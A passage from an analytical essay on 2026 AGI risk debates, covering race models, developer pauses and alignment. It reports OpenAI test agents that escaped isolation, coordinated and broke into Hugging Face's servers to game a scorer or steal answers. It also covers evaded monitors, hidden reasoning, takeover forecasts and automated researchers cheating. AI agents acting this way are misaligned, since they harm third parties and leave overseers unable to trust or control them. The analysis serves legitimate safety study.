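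Narayanan and Kapoor also predicted that AI wouldn't do meaningfully better than trained people at forecasting events such as elections, or at persuading people to act against their own interests. The prediction about persuasion is hard to refute. If AI proved much better than professional canvassers at raising money for charity, for example, that wouldn't refute it, because the donors might be glad they gave. But it would then be surprising if AI had no advantage in raising money for a bad cause.

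The forecasting prediction is harder to test fairly. Narayanan and Kapoor count people's tools as part of human ability, so better AI could improve the human forecasts as well as the AI's. An AI can hardly beat a human team that is allowed to use it.

Events in 2026 also challenged the claim that risks arise when people deploy AI, not when they develop it. When OpenAI paused training that autumn, it evidently thought its models could do harm before any customer used them. In a footnote to their guide, Narayanan and Kapoor concede that they are more likely to be wrong if AI learns to improve itself. GPT-6.2 Astra doesn't meet that condition, since people still direct the work, but its "high" rating for speeding up AI development makes the concession more important.

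### Misuse doesn't wait for adoption

Slow adoption offers little protection against criminals, who don't have to retrain a workforce or satisfy a regulator. Narayanan and Kapoor accept this in their reply to Thompson. They would rely on making society more resilient to attacks. For example, hospitals and power companies would use AI to find security flaws in their own software, and laboratories that make custom DNA would screen orders.

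They oppose the alternative of keeping dangerous AI out of most people's hands. They say that AI has no physical bottleneck comparable to enriched uranium for nuclear weapons, and that freely downloadable models are only months behind the best. The gigawatt data centres described earlier limit who can build the most advanced model first, but they do much less to limit who can match it later at lower cost. A government that wanted to keep such abilities scarce would therefore have to restrict more and more research.

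But resilience needs a competent government. Narayanan and Kapoor say that the American federal government isn't known for coordinating agencies or funding defences, and that it has done little so far even where both camps agree. This also weakens their broader case, because institutions might not use the time that slow adoption gives them to adapt.

### Remedies that conflict

Restricting access creates another danger, because the people who keep access gain power over everyone else. Boaz Barak, a computer scientist at Harvard who also works for OpenAI, made this conflict central to *It's 2030 and we fucked up. How did it happen?*, the July 2026 essay discussed in the previous section. He sorts bad futures into five overlapping families:

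- *Misuse.* People use AI to cause a catastrophe, such as a cyberattack or an epidemic.
- *Loss of control.* AI systems disempower people or harm them on a huge scale.
- *Concentration of power.* A few people take control of countries that are now democracies.
- *Authoritarian dominance.* AI shifts the balance of power between countries towards dictatorships.
- *Hot mess.* Many smaller failures combine into a disaster without a single cause.

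A measure against one of these can make another more likely:

| Measure | What it helps prevent | What it could make worse |
|---|---|---|
| Limit the best models to governments and trusted firms | Misuse | Concentration of power |
| Let everyone use the best models | Concentration of power | Misuse |
| Build AI that exposes its users' abuses | Concentration of power | Loss of control |
| Pause new models but keep selling old ones | Loss of control | The race for market share |

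Barak would keep restrictions narrow and let the public use advanced models under close monitoring. He imagines a North Korean intelligence officer who wants to use an American model to plan an attack. The officer may as well try if the model can only refuse, but trying becomes dangerous if the company might detect the plan. This deterrent works only while the company runs the model on its own computers, because the company can't monitor an officer who downloads a model and runs it at home.

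Barak would also use AI to watch governments. A court could let an AI monitor read secret files and then erase the monitor's memory, which it can't do with a human inspector. But a government bent on abusing its power might refuse the inspection or choose the monitor's instructions itself. Barak would therefore give legislatures, courts, journalists and ordinary citizens strong AI of their own, so he worries about any plan that reserves it for a few.

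Barak thinks that if AGI turns out badly, the most likely form is a hot mess. He compares it to the First World War, which grew far beyond what any of the governments had intended. In his example, job losses turn the public against AI, and opposition to data centres makes computing power scarce. Companies reserve what they have for their richest customers. After terrorists use AI in an attack, the American government tries to make people safer by restricting all new models to itself and the laboratories that build them. The ban on public access helps to start a war, because China responds with a secret programme of its own and one side eventually strikes first, believing it has a temporary lead.

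A catch-all category of disaster can more easily rank as the most likely one, because many different futures count towards it. If five serious but survivable failures each had an independent 30% chance, the chance of two or more would be about 47%. The real chance could be higher, since in Barak's story each failure helps to cause the next. But countries have survived recessions, terrorist attacks and arms races in the same decade, so he still needs a reason to think that these failures would reinforce one another instead of prompting people to fix them.

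Barak agrees with the pessimists that rule by a few people would be a bad outcome even if everyone were comfortable, but he doesn't think AGI will lead to it by default. He doesn't think today's models scheme against their users, and he trusts voters to defend their own interests. He expects AGI to turn out well on balance, and he doesn't think a pause would necessarily help. Governments moved quickly against COVID-19 but slowly against climate change, and they could waste the extra time if they treat AI more like climate change.

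## Does commercial competition defeat safety?

A pause, or a decision to stop at limited tools, works only if developers will give up speed even though their rivals might not. A. Nobody treats it as a law that developers won't. Game theory gives some reasons to agree with him and some to think he overstates this. In 2026 the leading developers also provided the first good evidence of what they do when safety slows them down.

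### The race model

Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, imagine several teams competing to build the first powerful AI. Each team chooses a level of safety between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is its skill minus its safety, and the highest score wins. The winner's safety level is the chance that its AI works. If the winner chose 0.7, there is a 30% chance of a disaster that affects everyone.

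Each team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0. It values a rival's success at 1 − e, where e stands for enmity. A team with e = 0 doesn't mind who wins, while a team with e = 1 thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster. Each team's skill is a random number between 0 and µ. A large µ means skill matters much more than cutting corners on safety.

In the simplest version, nobody knows how skilled any team is, including their own. Suppose all n teams have chosen safety s, and one of them considers cutting its own by a tiny amount ε. This raises its chance of winning by ε/µ. Winning rather than losing is worth s × e to the team, so the cut gains it εse/µ. But the team had a 1/n chance of winning anyway, and in that case it now runs an extra risk of ε, which costs it ε/n. It stops cutting when the gain equals the cost, which happens at

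s = µ / (e × n)

or at complete safety if this comes to more than 1. At that point no team can do better by changing its own choice alone, a situation that game theorists call a Nash equilibrium. With µ = 1 and e = 1, two teams would run a 50% risk of disaster and five teams an 80% risk. If the two teams halved their enmity, both would choose complete safety.

Armstrong and colleagues then let the teams learn more. If each team knows only its own skill, skilled teams can afford precautions and weak ones gamble. If everyone knows everyone's skill, the leader needs only enough haste to stay ahead of the runner-up. Its safety level is its lead divided by e, so a close race is very dangerous. Their formulas give these chances of disaster when µ = 2:

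| Teams and enmity | Nobody knows any team's skill | Each knows its own | Everyone knows everyone's |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two teams, e = 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| Two teams, e = 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| Five teams, e = 0.5 | 20% | 44% | 45% |
| Five teams, e = 1 | 60% | 67% | 67% |

More teams and more enmity make disaster more likely in this model and, more surprisingly, so does more knowledge. But when each team knows only its own skill and skill matters a great deal, extra teams can make the race slightly safer, because the winner is less likely to be one of the weak teams that gamble. With µ = 4 and e = 0.5, for example, the risk falls from 4.7% with two teams to 4.0% with five.

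The model leaves out customers, courts and regulators, and it doesn't allow teams to stop halfway or sign an agreement. Enmity is also hard to estimate. A firm that loses a market loses money, but a government that expects a rival to conquer it may well consider defeat as bad as a disaster. Other things being equal, the model therefore implies that a race between hostile states is more dangerous than one between firms.

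### A game between two firms

A smaller game shows what would make a firm careful. Two firms compete for a prize worth 100. A careful launch has a 5% risk of disaster, and a hasty launch has a 30% risk. A hasty firm beats a careful one 90% of the time. If both are careful or both are hasty, each wins half the time. If the winner's launch ends in disaster, nobody gets the prize and each firm loses L.

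A hasty firm facing a careful rival wins 90% of the time, and 70% of its launches succeed, so it can expect 0.9 × 0.7 × 100 = 63 from the prize. The chance of disaster is 0.9 × 30% + 0.1 × 5% = 27.5%. The same arithmetic gives the firm's other expected results:

| | Rival is careful | Rival is hasty |
|---|---|---|
| Firm is careful | 47.5 − 0.05L | 9.5 − 0.275L |
| Firm is hasty | 63 − 0.275L | 35 − 0.3L |

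If its rival is careful, the firm does better by being careful too when 0.225L is more than 15.5, or L is above about 69. If its rival is hasty, the firm does better by being hasty as long as 0.025L is less than 25.5, or L is below 1,020. The second threshold is much higher because a firm that is careful alone lowers the chance of disaster only from 30% to 27.5%, and gives up most of its chance of the prize.

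If L is below 69, both firms rush, though both would do better if both took care. Even at L = 0, each expects 35 when both rush and 47.5 when both take care. A. Nobody describes this situation. If L is above 1,020, both firms take care, whatever each expects the other to do.

When L is between 69 and 1,020, both patterns are stable because each firm does best to match its rival, whether that means taking care or rushing. If L is 200, a firm should take care when it thinks there is at least a 41% chance that its rival will. That threshold is 77% if L is 100 and 12% if L is 500. Inspections or audited tests could give each firm enough confidence in its rival, even if both remain selfish.

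This is compatible with the race model, in which knowledge made things worse, because the two concern different kinds of knowledge. Teams in the race model learn how skilled their rivals are, which tells them how close the race is, while teams in this game learn how careful their rivals are. An inspector who reported on teams' precautions but not their progress would provide the helpful kind of knowledge without the harmful kind.

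The result depends heavily on the chosen numbers. If the firms believed a hasty launch carried only a 10% risk, L would have to exceed about 744 for a firm to stay careful when its rival was careful, so optimism about AI can cause a race even when a disaster would be very harmful. The speed advantage of haste matters just as much. If the hasty firm won only 60% of races, care would be the better choice against either a careful or a hasty rival, even at L = 0.

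The law can also change L. A company can't lose more than it owns, so one worth 50 might rush even if a disaster would do thousands in damage to the rest of the world (though its executives may care about that too). A fine for rushing would help even if the firm lost nothing in a disaster. If regulators always caught firms that rushed, a fine of 16 would be enough to keep a firm careful when its rival is careful, and a fine of 26 would be enough when its rival rushes.

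### Should a country race?

Governments face a similar choice with higher stakes. *Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) rejects the view that a country should race because whoever controls AGI first could dominate everyone else. On that view, two countries each get a payoff of 3 if neither races and 2 if both do. If only one races, it gets 4 and the other gets 0. Racing is then the better choice for each country, whatever the other does.

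They change two of these numbers. They cut the result of a race between the two from 2 to 1, because racing makes several catastrophes more likely, including a preventive war and the gradual handover of power to machines. Solving alignment wouldn't by itself prevent either. A race also leaves less time for safety research. If development goes twice as fast, researchers have half as long to work with each generation of models before a stronger one replaces it.

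They also cut the reward for racing alone from 4 to 3, because a lead may not bring dominance. A country might need to be 15 levels of ability ahead instead of one, and its rivals could steal the model or sabotage the data centre before it got that far.

The new numbers don't quite support Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum's conclusion. If its rival holds back, a country now gets 3 whether it races or not. If its rival races, it gets 1 by racing and 0 by holding back. Racing therefore never does worse and sometimes does better, so a country with any doubt that its rival will hold back would still race. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum warn against reading much into the exact values, and lowering the reward for racing alone from 3 to 2.9 would be enough to produce the same situation as the middle range of the two-firm game. They look to treaties with verification and penalties to make cheating less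 attractive, but admit that there are few concrete proposals for enforcing one.

Their better argument is that a country's choice affects its rival's. A government that races may convince its rival that restraint is hopeless. They take no position on whether to race against a country that is certain to race, because they think no country is certain to. They also argue that no AGI race was under way in 2025, since governments were investing little in the most advanced systems, researchers still moved between countries, and developers were giving away many strong models.

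American policy has since given them less reason for hope. InfoCom's *OpenAI, Anthropic και DeepMind συνεργάζονται για την ασφάλεια της AI* (2026) reports that President Trump rejected calls to slow down, arguing that China would get ahead.

### What the developers promised

Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), a model that reaches a "high" level of dangerous ability needs strong safeguards before release. If a model reaches a "critical" level, OpenAI must stop developing it until the company has specified adequate safeguards. But OpenAI may lower its safeguards if it can rigorously confirm that a rival has released a comparably dangerous system without comparable safeguards. It must first judge that this wouldn't meaningfully increase the overall risk, and it must announce the change and remain more protective than the rival.

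If two firms both followed the requirement to remain more protective, neither could undercut the other's safeguards. A third firm with no such rule could still lead both to weaken theirs to just above its own level. The judgement about overall risk is easier to abuse, because once one dangerous model is on sale, each further one seems to add little risk. OpenAI may change the exception, since it began rewriting the framework in August 2026.

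Anthropic had made a firmer promise, which was to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. It dropped that promise in February 2026. According to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026), the company would no longer pause unless it had a significant lead over its competitors. The leading team in the race model follows much the same rule when all teams can see each other's skill, taking fewer precautions as its lead shrinks.

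Anthropic's decision is strong evidence that competition can defeat a written promise, but not necessarily evidence of bad faith. In the two-firm game, a careful firm competing with a hasty one gives up a lot for a small reduction in risk. A firm that believes it is the more responsible of the two may also think the world is safer if it stays ahead, but every developer can believe that it is the more responsible one.

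Pessimists can also point to an August report by iXBT, a Russian technology site, that OpenAI had disbanded its Preparedness team, which dealt with extreme risks. The team's work reportedly went to other departments. This is weaker evidence, because such a change could either dilute responsibility for safety or spread it more widely.

### What they did

Both firms then slowed down. In early August, Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reported that OpenAI couldn't rule out "critical" hacking ability in its next model and was pausing internal work that fell short of stricter security rules. Later that month, OpenAI disclosed in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* a two-week pause in reinforcement learning (training by trial, error and reward) on the models it meant to release next. It also kept its largest planned training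 run on hold. Anthropic announced in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) that it had paused its riskier training environments for several weeks.

OpenAI's September pause followed and lasted until 1 October, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. The company had planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra that month but shelved it.

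A firm that always put speed ahead of safety would have released GPT-6.1 Astra and kept training. So competition does not always defeat safety, at least for firms near the front.

The pauses do less to refute the weaker claim that competition will defeat safety when it matters most. All of them were short and followed embarrassing failures, in which the firms' own models had got into places they weren't supposed to reach. A visible failure gives a firm selfish reasons to act, because customers may leave and regulators may step in. In the game, it raises both L and the firm's estimate of how risky haste is. None was a long pause over a danger that wasn't yet visible, which is the kind Yudkowsky and Soares fear.

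OpenAI's own rule about critical models also delayed Astra less than one might expect. On 1 September, OpenAI confirmed in *Path to Astra* that the model had reached the critical level and required stronger safeguards. It began releasing the model two days later. The rule allows development to continue once the safeguards exist, so OpenAI broke no promise, but the rule lets a company under competitive pressure decide when its own safeguards are good enough.

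Outsiders have only begun to check such decisions. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that two independent groups, METR and Redwood Research, reviewed OpenAI's internal system earlier in the year. They found several weaknesses, including one that AI agents could have used to hide hundreds of actions from monitoring. OpenAI told the groups that it had patched the weaknesses affecting its production safeguards, but the groups hadn't verified the fixes. A rival judging whether OpenAI was being careful would have had to trust OpenAI's claim about those fixes.

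### Did the pauses cost market position?

Altman and Brockman write in *People must remain in control of the future*, their OpenAI essay proposing limits on superintelligence, that the September pause came "at a real competitive cost". They give no figure, and they have a motive to stress the disadvantage because they are arguing for shared standards that would also bind their rivals.

The lost time is easier to estimate. OpenAI lost two weeks of some training in August and 11 days of its most advanced training in September. Customers got GPT-6.2 Astra on 17 November instead of GPT-6.1 in October, a delay of two and a half to seven weeks. Such a delay matters in a fast market, but OpenAI remained one of the leaders.

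Permanent safeguards may slow a company more than pauses do. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, reports that OpenAI's new monitoring adds about 20% computing overhead. If so, work that used to take ten months on a given set of chips would take 12. A rival without monitoring would gain two months on OpenAI every year, although a rival that suffered a serious breach could easily lose more than that. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) confirms that the company's new requirements slow its releases.

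Investors didn't obviously punish caution. Under30CEO's *AI Development Speed Limits* (2026) describes Anthropic's stock market listing in November as a record. Anthropic had paused some of its training that summer and warned of catastrophic risks in its filing, so the listing fits the view that caution costs a firm little. It fits equally well with the view that Anthropic gained from OpenAI's troubles. As of December 2026, no public figures show whether either company lost customers because it paused, or how many.

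### Calls for a joint slowdown

Developers can avoid most of the competitive disadvantage of slowing down if they do it together. Amodei called for this in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, which, according to the news agency ANI's *Sam Altman, Elon Musk endorse Dario Amodei's suggestion to slow pace of AI development* (2026), proposed that outside evaluators work inside each developer, that the industry coordinate its pace, and that governments cooperate worldwide. Anthropic committed to the evaluators without waiting for anyone else, and Altman promised to match it. InfoCom adds that Demis Hassabis, head of Google's AI laboratory DeepMind, also supported Amodei's call. OpenAI, Anthropic and DeepMind had already been working together on safety for several weeks, though OpenAI's policy chief, Chris Lehane, gave no details.

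A company gives up little by endorsing a slowdown that starts only after others join, and it can even profit from doing so. Aidan Gomez, the chief executive of the smaller developer Cohere, argued that the leading companies' calls for stricter safety could preserve their lead by letting them write the rules for everyone else. He may be right about the effect even if the leaders are sincere. In the race model, fewer competitors usually mean less danger, so a measure that protects the public could also protect the largest firms from competition.

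American competition law is another obstacle. Lawyers have warned that courts could treat a joint slowdown as an illegal agreement to restrict output. Amodei asked the government to consider an exemption for safety work, but Lehane thought none was necessary. Legislation would avoid the problem. InfoCom reports that OpenAI supports the proposed FRONTIER Act, which would require developers to submit new models to independent evaluators. Senators were also drafting a bill to let the commerce secretary order safety tests before release.

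At the end of September, six technology companies signed a White House accord that provides for internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee. The Associated Press (2026), in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*, describes it as voluntary. The two-firm game suggests that in the middle range, where a firm that trusts the others has no reason to cheat, such an accord could hold without penalties if the auditors are credible. If L is below 69, a firm gains by cheating even when it trusts the others, and the accord will fail without fines.

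An agreement on pace also needs a way to measure progress. In November, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed perplexity, which measures how badly a model predicts the next piece of a text. Developers would agree not to go below a certain score until they could understand and monitor the models they already had. OpenAI published its own scores, which Under30CEO reports as roughly 0.99 for GPT-3.5, 0.91 for GPT-4 and less than 0.8 for the newest models. Pachocki hasn't named a first limit, and no developer is bound by one.

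A firm could keep to a limit on perplexity and still race to build more capable models. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, thezvi points out that perplexity measures only the first stage of training, and that scores from different model families are hard to compare. OpenAI's scores barely changed in the three years between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, while later stages of training improved its models enormously. A limit on perplexity alone would have left almost all of that progress unrestricted.

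Publishing the scores also carries the risk that Armstrong and colleagues identified. Competitors now have a better idea of how close they are to OpenAI, and in the Armstrong model a leader with a close rival takes fewer precautions. The disclosure helps safety if it leads to an agreement, but otherwise may harm it. OpenAI did give its rivals useful information, somewhat to its own disadvantage, which makes its call for shared limits more credible than words alone.

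### Capitalism or competition?

In the title of his essay, A. Nobody blames capitalism, but most of his argument applies to any competition. The race model doesn't include profit, and its equations would be the same for two armies or two state laboratories. Even a single world government would have institutes that competed for money and prestige.

History supports the broader diagnosis. The Soviet Union had no capitalists, yet it secretly expanded its biological weapons programme after signing the 1972 treaty that banned such weapons. In 1979 one of its plants leaked anthrax over Sverdlovsk and killed more than 60 people. The treaty had no inspections, so neither side could be sure that the other was complying.

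Commercial competition does not always make products dangerous. Aircraft makers compete fiercely, but flying is very safe, largely because regulators hold them all to the same rules. This system sometimes fails, as it did with the 737 MAX, which Boeing developed in a hurry to match a new Airbus. Two crashes killed 346 people in 2018 and 2019, and regulators then grounded the aircraft worldwide. They could respond because a plane crash does not stop regulators from working, but a loss of control over AI might.

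Capitalism makes an AI race more dangerous in some ways and less dangerous in others. Investors pay for more competitors, and limited liability reduces what each one can lose. But rival firms are usually less hostile to each other than rival states are, and a court can order a firm to hand over its test results. Nationalising AI could therefore replace several moderately hostile teams with two very hostile ones. In the race model with µ = 2 and every team's skill known, five teams with enmity of 0.5 have a 45% chance of disaster, and two teams with enmity of 1 have a 42% chance. These figures are only illustrations, but they suggest that removing profit from AI would reduce the danger little if the race between countries became more hostile.

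Public ownership might be a sufficient remedy if the profit motive were the main cause, but if competition is the cause, both firms and governments need common rules that somebody enforces.

### What would settle the question

The events of 2026 showed that a leading developer will sometimes give up speed for safety, but not whether it would do so for long, against a danger that only its own tests revealed, while its rivals carried on. If a developer held back a clearly superior model for a year under those conditions and remained a leader, that would be powerful evidence against the pessimists. If it ended the pause after a month because customers were leaving, or if its board replaced the chief executive who had ordered the pause, the pessimists would have a strong case.

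In the meantime, researchers could use sales figures to compare how business customers' spending changed at a firm that paused and at a rival that didn't. The pauses of 2026 make a poor experiment because OpenAI and Anthropic slowed down within weeks of each other, but monthly spending data might still reveal a large effect.

Auditors could also test the race model directly by recording how long each developer tests an AI system before release. If the race model is right, developers will test less when a rival is close behind, and weaker developers will skimp on safety more than stronger ones. If testing times stay the same however close the race becomes, reputation, law or conscience influences developers more than the model allows for.

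An agreement will be hardest to keep when one signatory reaches an agreed limit before the others. That signatory will have the most to gain by continuing, and its rivals will be watching to see whether it stops.

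## Can AGI be made to do what people intend?

How much harm a race to build AGI does depends partly on how hard alignment is. Even a hurried developer could spend two extra weeks aligning an AGI, but nobody would spend 20 extra years on it without rules that held everyone back. Pessimists therefore need to show only that alignment will fail in the time and with the money that competition allows, not that it is impossible.

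The optimistic case doesn't require perfect alignment. AI systems can make plenty of mistakes as long as people notice and correct them, but irreversible failures have to be very rare. If the chance of one were 1% a year, the chance of at least one in 50 years would be about 39%. At 0.1% a year, it would be about 5%.

### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well its models could break into software. It ran them as tens of thousands of AI agents, which it meant to isolate from one another and from the internet. Hundreds of them got out and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the agents ran their own code on 41 of the company's production servers.

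OpenAI invited two researchers from METR and one from Redwood Research to investigate. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) describes about 1,200 agents that found a way to communicate and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files in less than a week. About 700 of them joined the attack.

The agents were trying to pass their test, and many had tasks they couldn't complete in the intended way. According to OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report*, no model had ever solved 198 of the test's 898 tasks, and these made up 93% of the tasks the agents discussed with one another. An unsolved task was therefore about 47 times as likely to be discussed as a solved one.

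Within hours, the agents had found the right answers by a shortcut. But they assumed that the automatic scorer would also check how they had got them, so they looked for ways to fool it. Wijk and colleagues conclude that the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked. OpenAI hadn't set up any check on how the agents got their answers, and they could have passed just by submitting them.

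OpenAI says instead that the agents wanted to steal solutions. Of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour, 97 showed interest in the scorer and 89 in solutions or records of earlier attempts. The scorer was the main motive for about 60% and solutions or records for about 30%. These figures are rough because an AI model sorted the motives and the investigators had no time to check its work carefully. With either motive, the agents were reward hacking, which means earning a reward without doing the task as intended.

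For pessimists, the most worrying finding is that the agents often recognised that they were going beyond their instructions. Some questioned whether the attack was ethical, but this very rarely stopped them. One refused to take part, and another avoided shutting down or deleting Hugging Face's machines but kept using stolen access. Agents also gave up their own chance of passing to gather information for the others, though nobody had told them to cooperate.

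Other developers have had similar failures. Axios reports that Anthropic and Meta both said in the weeks after the attack that their models had hacked real systems during tests.

### Was it an ordinary training mistake?

OpenAI traced part of the behaviour to training. In one exercise, an agent had to recreate a program without seeing the original. It obtained the original, copied it and received a reward, which made similar cheating more likely. OpenAI found that cheating rose over the training runs that led to the July attack. *The Hugging Face Incident*, an essay on the blog Astral Codex Ten, argues that this is to be expected when developers train models to succeed at tasks, because the training also teaches them to want success by unintended means.

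If the cause was bad grading, developers can partly fix the problem by grading better. *OpenAI Offers Straight Laced Postmortem*, a critique of OpenAI's report, argues that the company is wrong to treat the problem as mostly ordinary. This objection has some support. OpenAI had probably never rewarded a model for breaking into another company, so the agents seem to have extended a habit of cheating to a new and much more serious act.

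OpenAI also points out that the agents lacked many of the safeguards it gives customers. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), a research model for internal use only was mainly responsible. In preliminary experiments after the attack, the instructions and software from OpenAI's products made models over 100 times less likely to break into systems outside their task. That figure is the company's own, from experiments it designed with hindsight. Even a hundredfold reduction would leave about seven of the 700 attackers, and in July a single agent's discovery drew in hundreds of others.

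Cotra writes in *The Hugging Face attack surprised me* that six months before the July attack, the typical known case of reward hacking was a single agent that edited a test or opened an answer file. She thinks the July attack was more than halfway from there to a full AI takeover. She expects that by about the end of February 2027, AI agents will probably be able to keep a secret operation running inside an AI company. They could then recruit newer models and gradually take over the company's work.

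The halfway estimate is hard to defend, because nobody knows how difficult the remaining steps are. An agent would have to hide from people for months, whereas the July agents concentrated on fooling an automatic scorer. Cotra acknowledges that they weren't trying very hard to be sneaky, but she worries that they easily could have, and that companies may not get such a clear warning again.

### Bounded misalignment

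Barak is more hopeful and thinks that when today's models fail, they do so in ways still related to the task. He calls this "bounded misalignment" in *It's 2030 and we fucked up. How did it happen?*, published shortly before the attack became public, and contrasts it with scheming, in which a model secretly pursues a long-term goal of its own.

Barak's hope that AI systems can police one another depends on this distinction, because models with bounded misalignment would have no common hidden goal to protect. Developers could also use their strongest models as monitors without worrying that a stronger monitor is less trustworthy. Barak offers this as an impression, without a precise definition or proof.

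The July attack mostly fits his description, since the agents' actions were related to passing their test. The forum essay *Are we existentially threatened by the type of AI* calls the behaviour "score-seeking", meaning a model tries to get a high score from whatever is grading it, regardless of instructions or side effects. But agents with different tasks worked together against their instructions. Barak's argument for AI monitors assumes that a model and its monitor won't work together in this way.

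A monitor, by contrast, normally earns its score by reporting misconduct, so a score-seeking monitor might report the same model that it would have helped as a fellow test-taker. When the forum essay appeared, nobody outside OpenAI knew whether the July models would have done this. OpenAI has since reported that its reviewing model would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in each record of the attack that it tested.

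The independent investigation gives a less reassuring example, which shows that a monitor can fail by interpreting agents' conduct too charitably, even if it isn't conspiring with them. Wijk and colleagues had too much material to read themselves, so they used GPT-5.6 Sol to analyse it, although copies of that model made up about 5% of the agents involved. They didn't catch it lying, but it often adopted the viewpoint of the agent it was reading about, and in one case it failed to make clear that an agent's conduct was malicious and deceptive.

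Copies of the same model may also make the same mistakes. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* argues that misalignment of this kind can be highly correlated, so when one copy goes wrong, others are likely to as well. In July, more than 90% of the agents that had been on the message board for at least four hours joined the attack. If every copy of a monitor misses the same 5% of failures, running 1,000 copies won't catch them. Monitors built by different developers would probably share fewer blind spots.

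### Reading a model's reasoning

Advanced models write out their reasoning before they act, and people or other models can read it. The July agents' reasoning openly described their plans to deceive the scorer. Written reasoning is therefore one of the best sources of evidence about whether a model is scheming, as long as it reflects what the model is doing.

Suppose someone thinks there is a 20% chance that a model is a schemer. If reading its reasoning would expose a schemer 90% of the time and never raise a false alarm, finding nothing lowers that chance to about 2%. If it would expose a schemer 30% of the time, finding nothing lowers the chance only to about 15%.

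OpenAI has said that GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning is harder to monitor, which weakens the evidence that the model isn't scheming. This doesn't show that the model is hiding anything, since models might write less clearly for innocent reasons, such as abbreviating to save time. But developers could make the problem worse by punishing suspicious thoughts during training, which might teach a model to leave them out of its written reasoning. According to Wijk and colleagues, OpenAI tries to avoid training on its models' reasoning.

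### Can AI do the alignment work?

The best evidence for the optimists is *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, a study by Chen, Wen and Kirchner that Anthropic published in August 2026. The researchers had AI agents, all copies of Claude Opus 4.8, look for ways to reduce ten kinds of misbehaviour, including deception, power seeking and reward hacking. The agents read the literature, proposed a training method, tried it on a small model for about half an hour and used the results to improve it. Five agents worked on each problem for up to two days, sharing their findings on a forum.

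For each test, the researchers measured how much of the possible improvement a method achieved:

share of gap closed = (new score − old score) / (perfect score − old score)

They combined the tests for each kind of misbehaviour with a geometric mean, which favours methods that help on every test. A method that closed 90%, 90% and 10% of the gap on three tests would score about 43%, compared with 63% under an ordinary average. They also rejected methods that made the model noticeably worse at general knowledge, mathematics or following instructions.

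The agents made progress on all ten problems, closing between 26% and 96% of the gap. Their best methods also worked on tests the agents hadn't seen and on models up to 4.7 times as large. Anthropic's *Automated researchers mitigate alignment failures* reports that the agents closed 85% of the gap on deception on average, compared with 20% for methods proposed by six experienced researchers. The comparison favored the agents because the people had at most eight hours and couldn't revise their ideas after seeing results, while the agents' best method came from about 150 attempts.

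Another experiment is more relevant to whether AI can align its successors. Anthropic asked Claude Sonnet 5 to improve an early version of the stronger Claude Opus 4.8 that hadn't yet had most of its alignment training. In 60 hours, Sonnet 5 found a method that closed 65% of the gap, compared with 72% for the version that Anthropic released. If this worked with every generation, alignment might take human researchers much less time, and competition would be less of an obstacle.

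But the study covers only problems that researchers already know how to measure, not cases where people can't tell a good answer from a bad one, which is the main worry about superintelligence. Anthropic also didn't test whether the improvements survive extensive further training on other tasks, a serious gap because OpenAI found that cheating rose during such training. Some of the automated researchers also tried to cheat on their alignment research. A monitor found attempts in 39 of about 1,600 records, or 2.4%. Anthropic hopes it caught most of them, since Opus 4.8's attempts usually show in its reasoning, but warns that this may not be true of future models.

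Developers also rate the dangers of new models in system cards, the documents they publish with a release. A developer knows its model better than any outsider, but it also wants to sell the model and decides for itself how much risk is acceptable. Anthropic set a more useful standard in 2025, when it promised in its policy to identify the main risks from misaligned goals in sufficiently capable models and explain how it had reduced them. It also published a risk report with a review by METR. An outside review is worth more than a rating alone, especially if the reviewers can run their own tests.

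### Will misalignment grow or shrink?

AI systems already help to build their successors, so a fault in one generation could affect the next. Barak treats the succession as one continuously changing system, which he calls Agent(t), where t is time. He thinks its misalignment is very unlikely to stay exactly constant, so he expects it to either grow or shrink. He is optimistic that developers can make it shrink with enough effort and investment, without needing new discoveries, but he accepts that things could end badly if it grows.

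In a simple version of this argument, each generation's misalignment is a fixed multiple of the previous one's. If the multiple is 0.9, about 35% of the original misalignment remains after ten generations. If it is 1.1, misalignment grows to about 2.6 times the original. A small difference in how well each generation aligns the next could therefore determine whether misalignment shrinks or grows.

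But misalignment could also settle at a steady level. Suppose developers remove a fifth of the inherited misalignment in each generation, while new training adds two units. If m is the old level, the new level is

0.8m + 2

Wherever it starts, the level moves towards ten units and stays there, because developers then remove exactly as much as they add. Even a steady level could become more dangerous as people give AI more responsibility. A system that cheats once in 1,000 tasks is a nuisance when it fills in spreadsheets, but could cause a disaster if it ran a power grid.

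Barak acknowledges that a single number is a simplification. OpenAI found that in one of the training runs behind the July attack, the overall rate of unauthorised communication between agents stayed roughly constant while the more serious kind rose sharply, so someone who looked only at the overall rate would have missed the danger.

The forum essay on score-seeking warns that clumsy fixes could have a similar effect. Suppose a model has 90 bad habits that people can detect and ten that they can't. If training removes 95% of the visible habits but only 10% of the hidden ones, four or five visible habits and nine hidden ones remain. The developer sees a 95% improvement. The model is much less misaligned overall, but the remaining misalignment is harder to correct because two-thirds of the habits are now hidden, up from a tenth.

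### Does evidence from weaker systems carry over?

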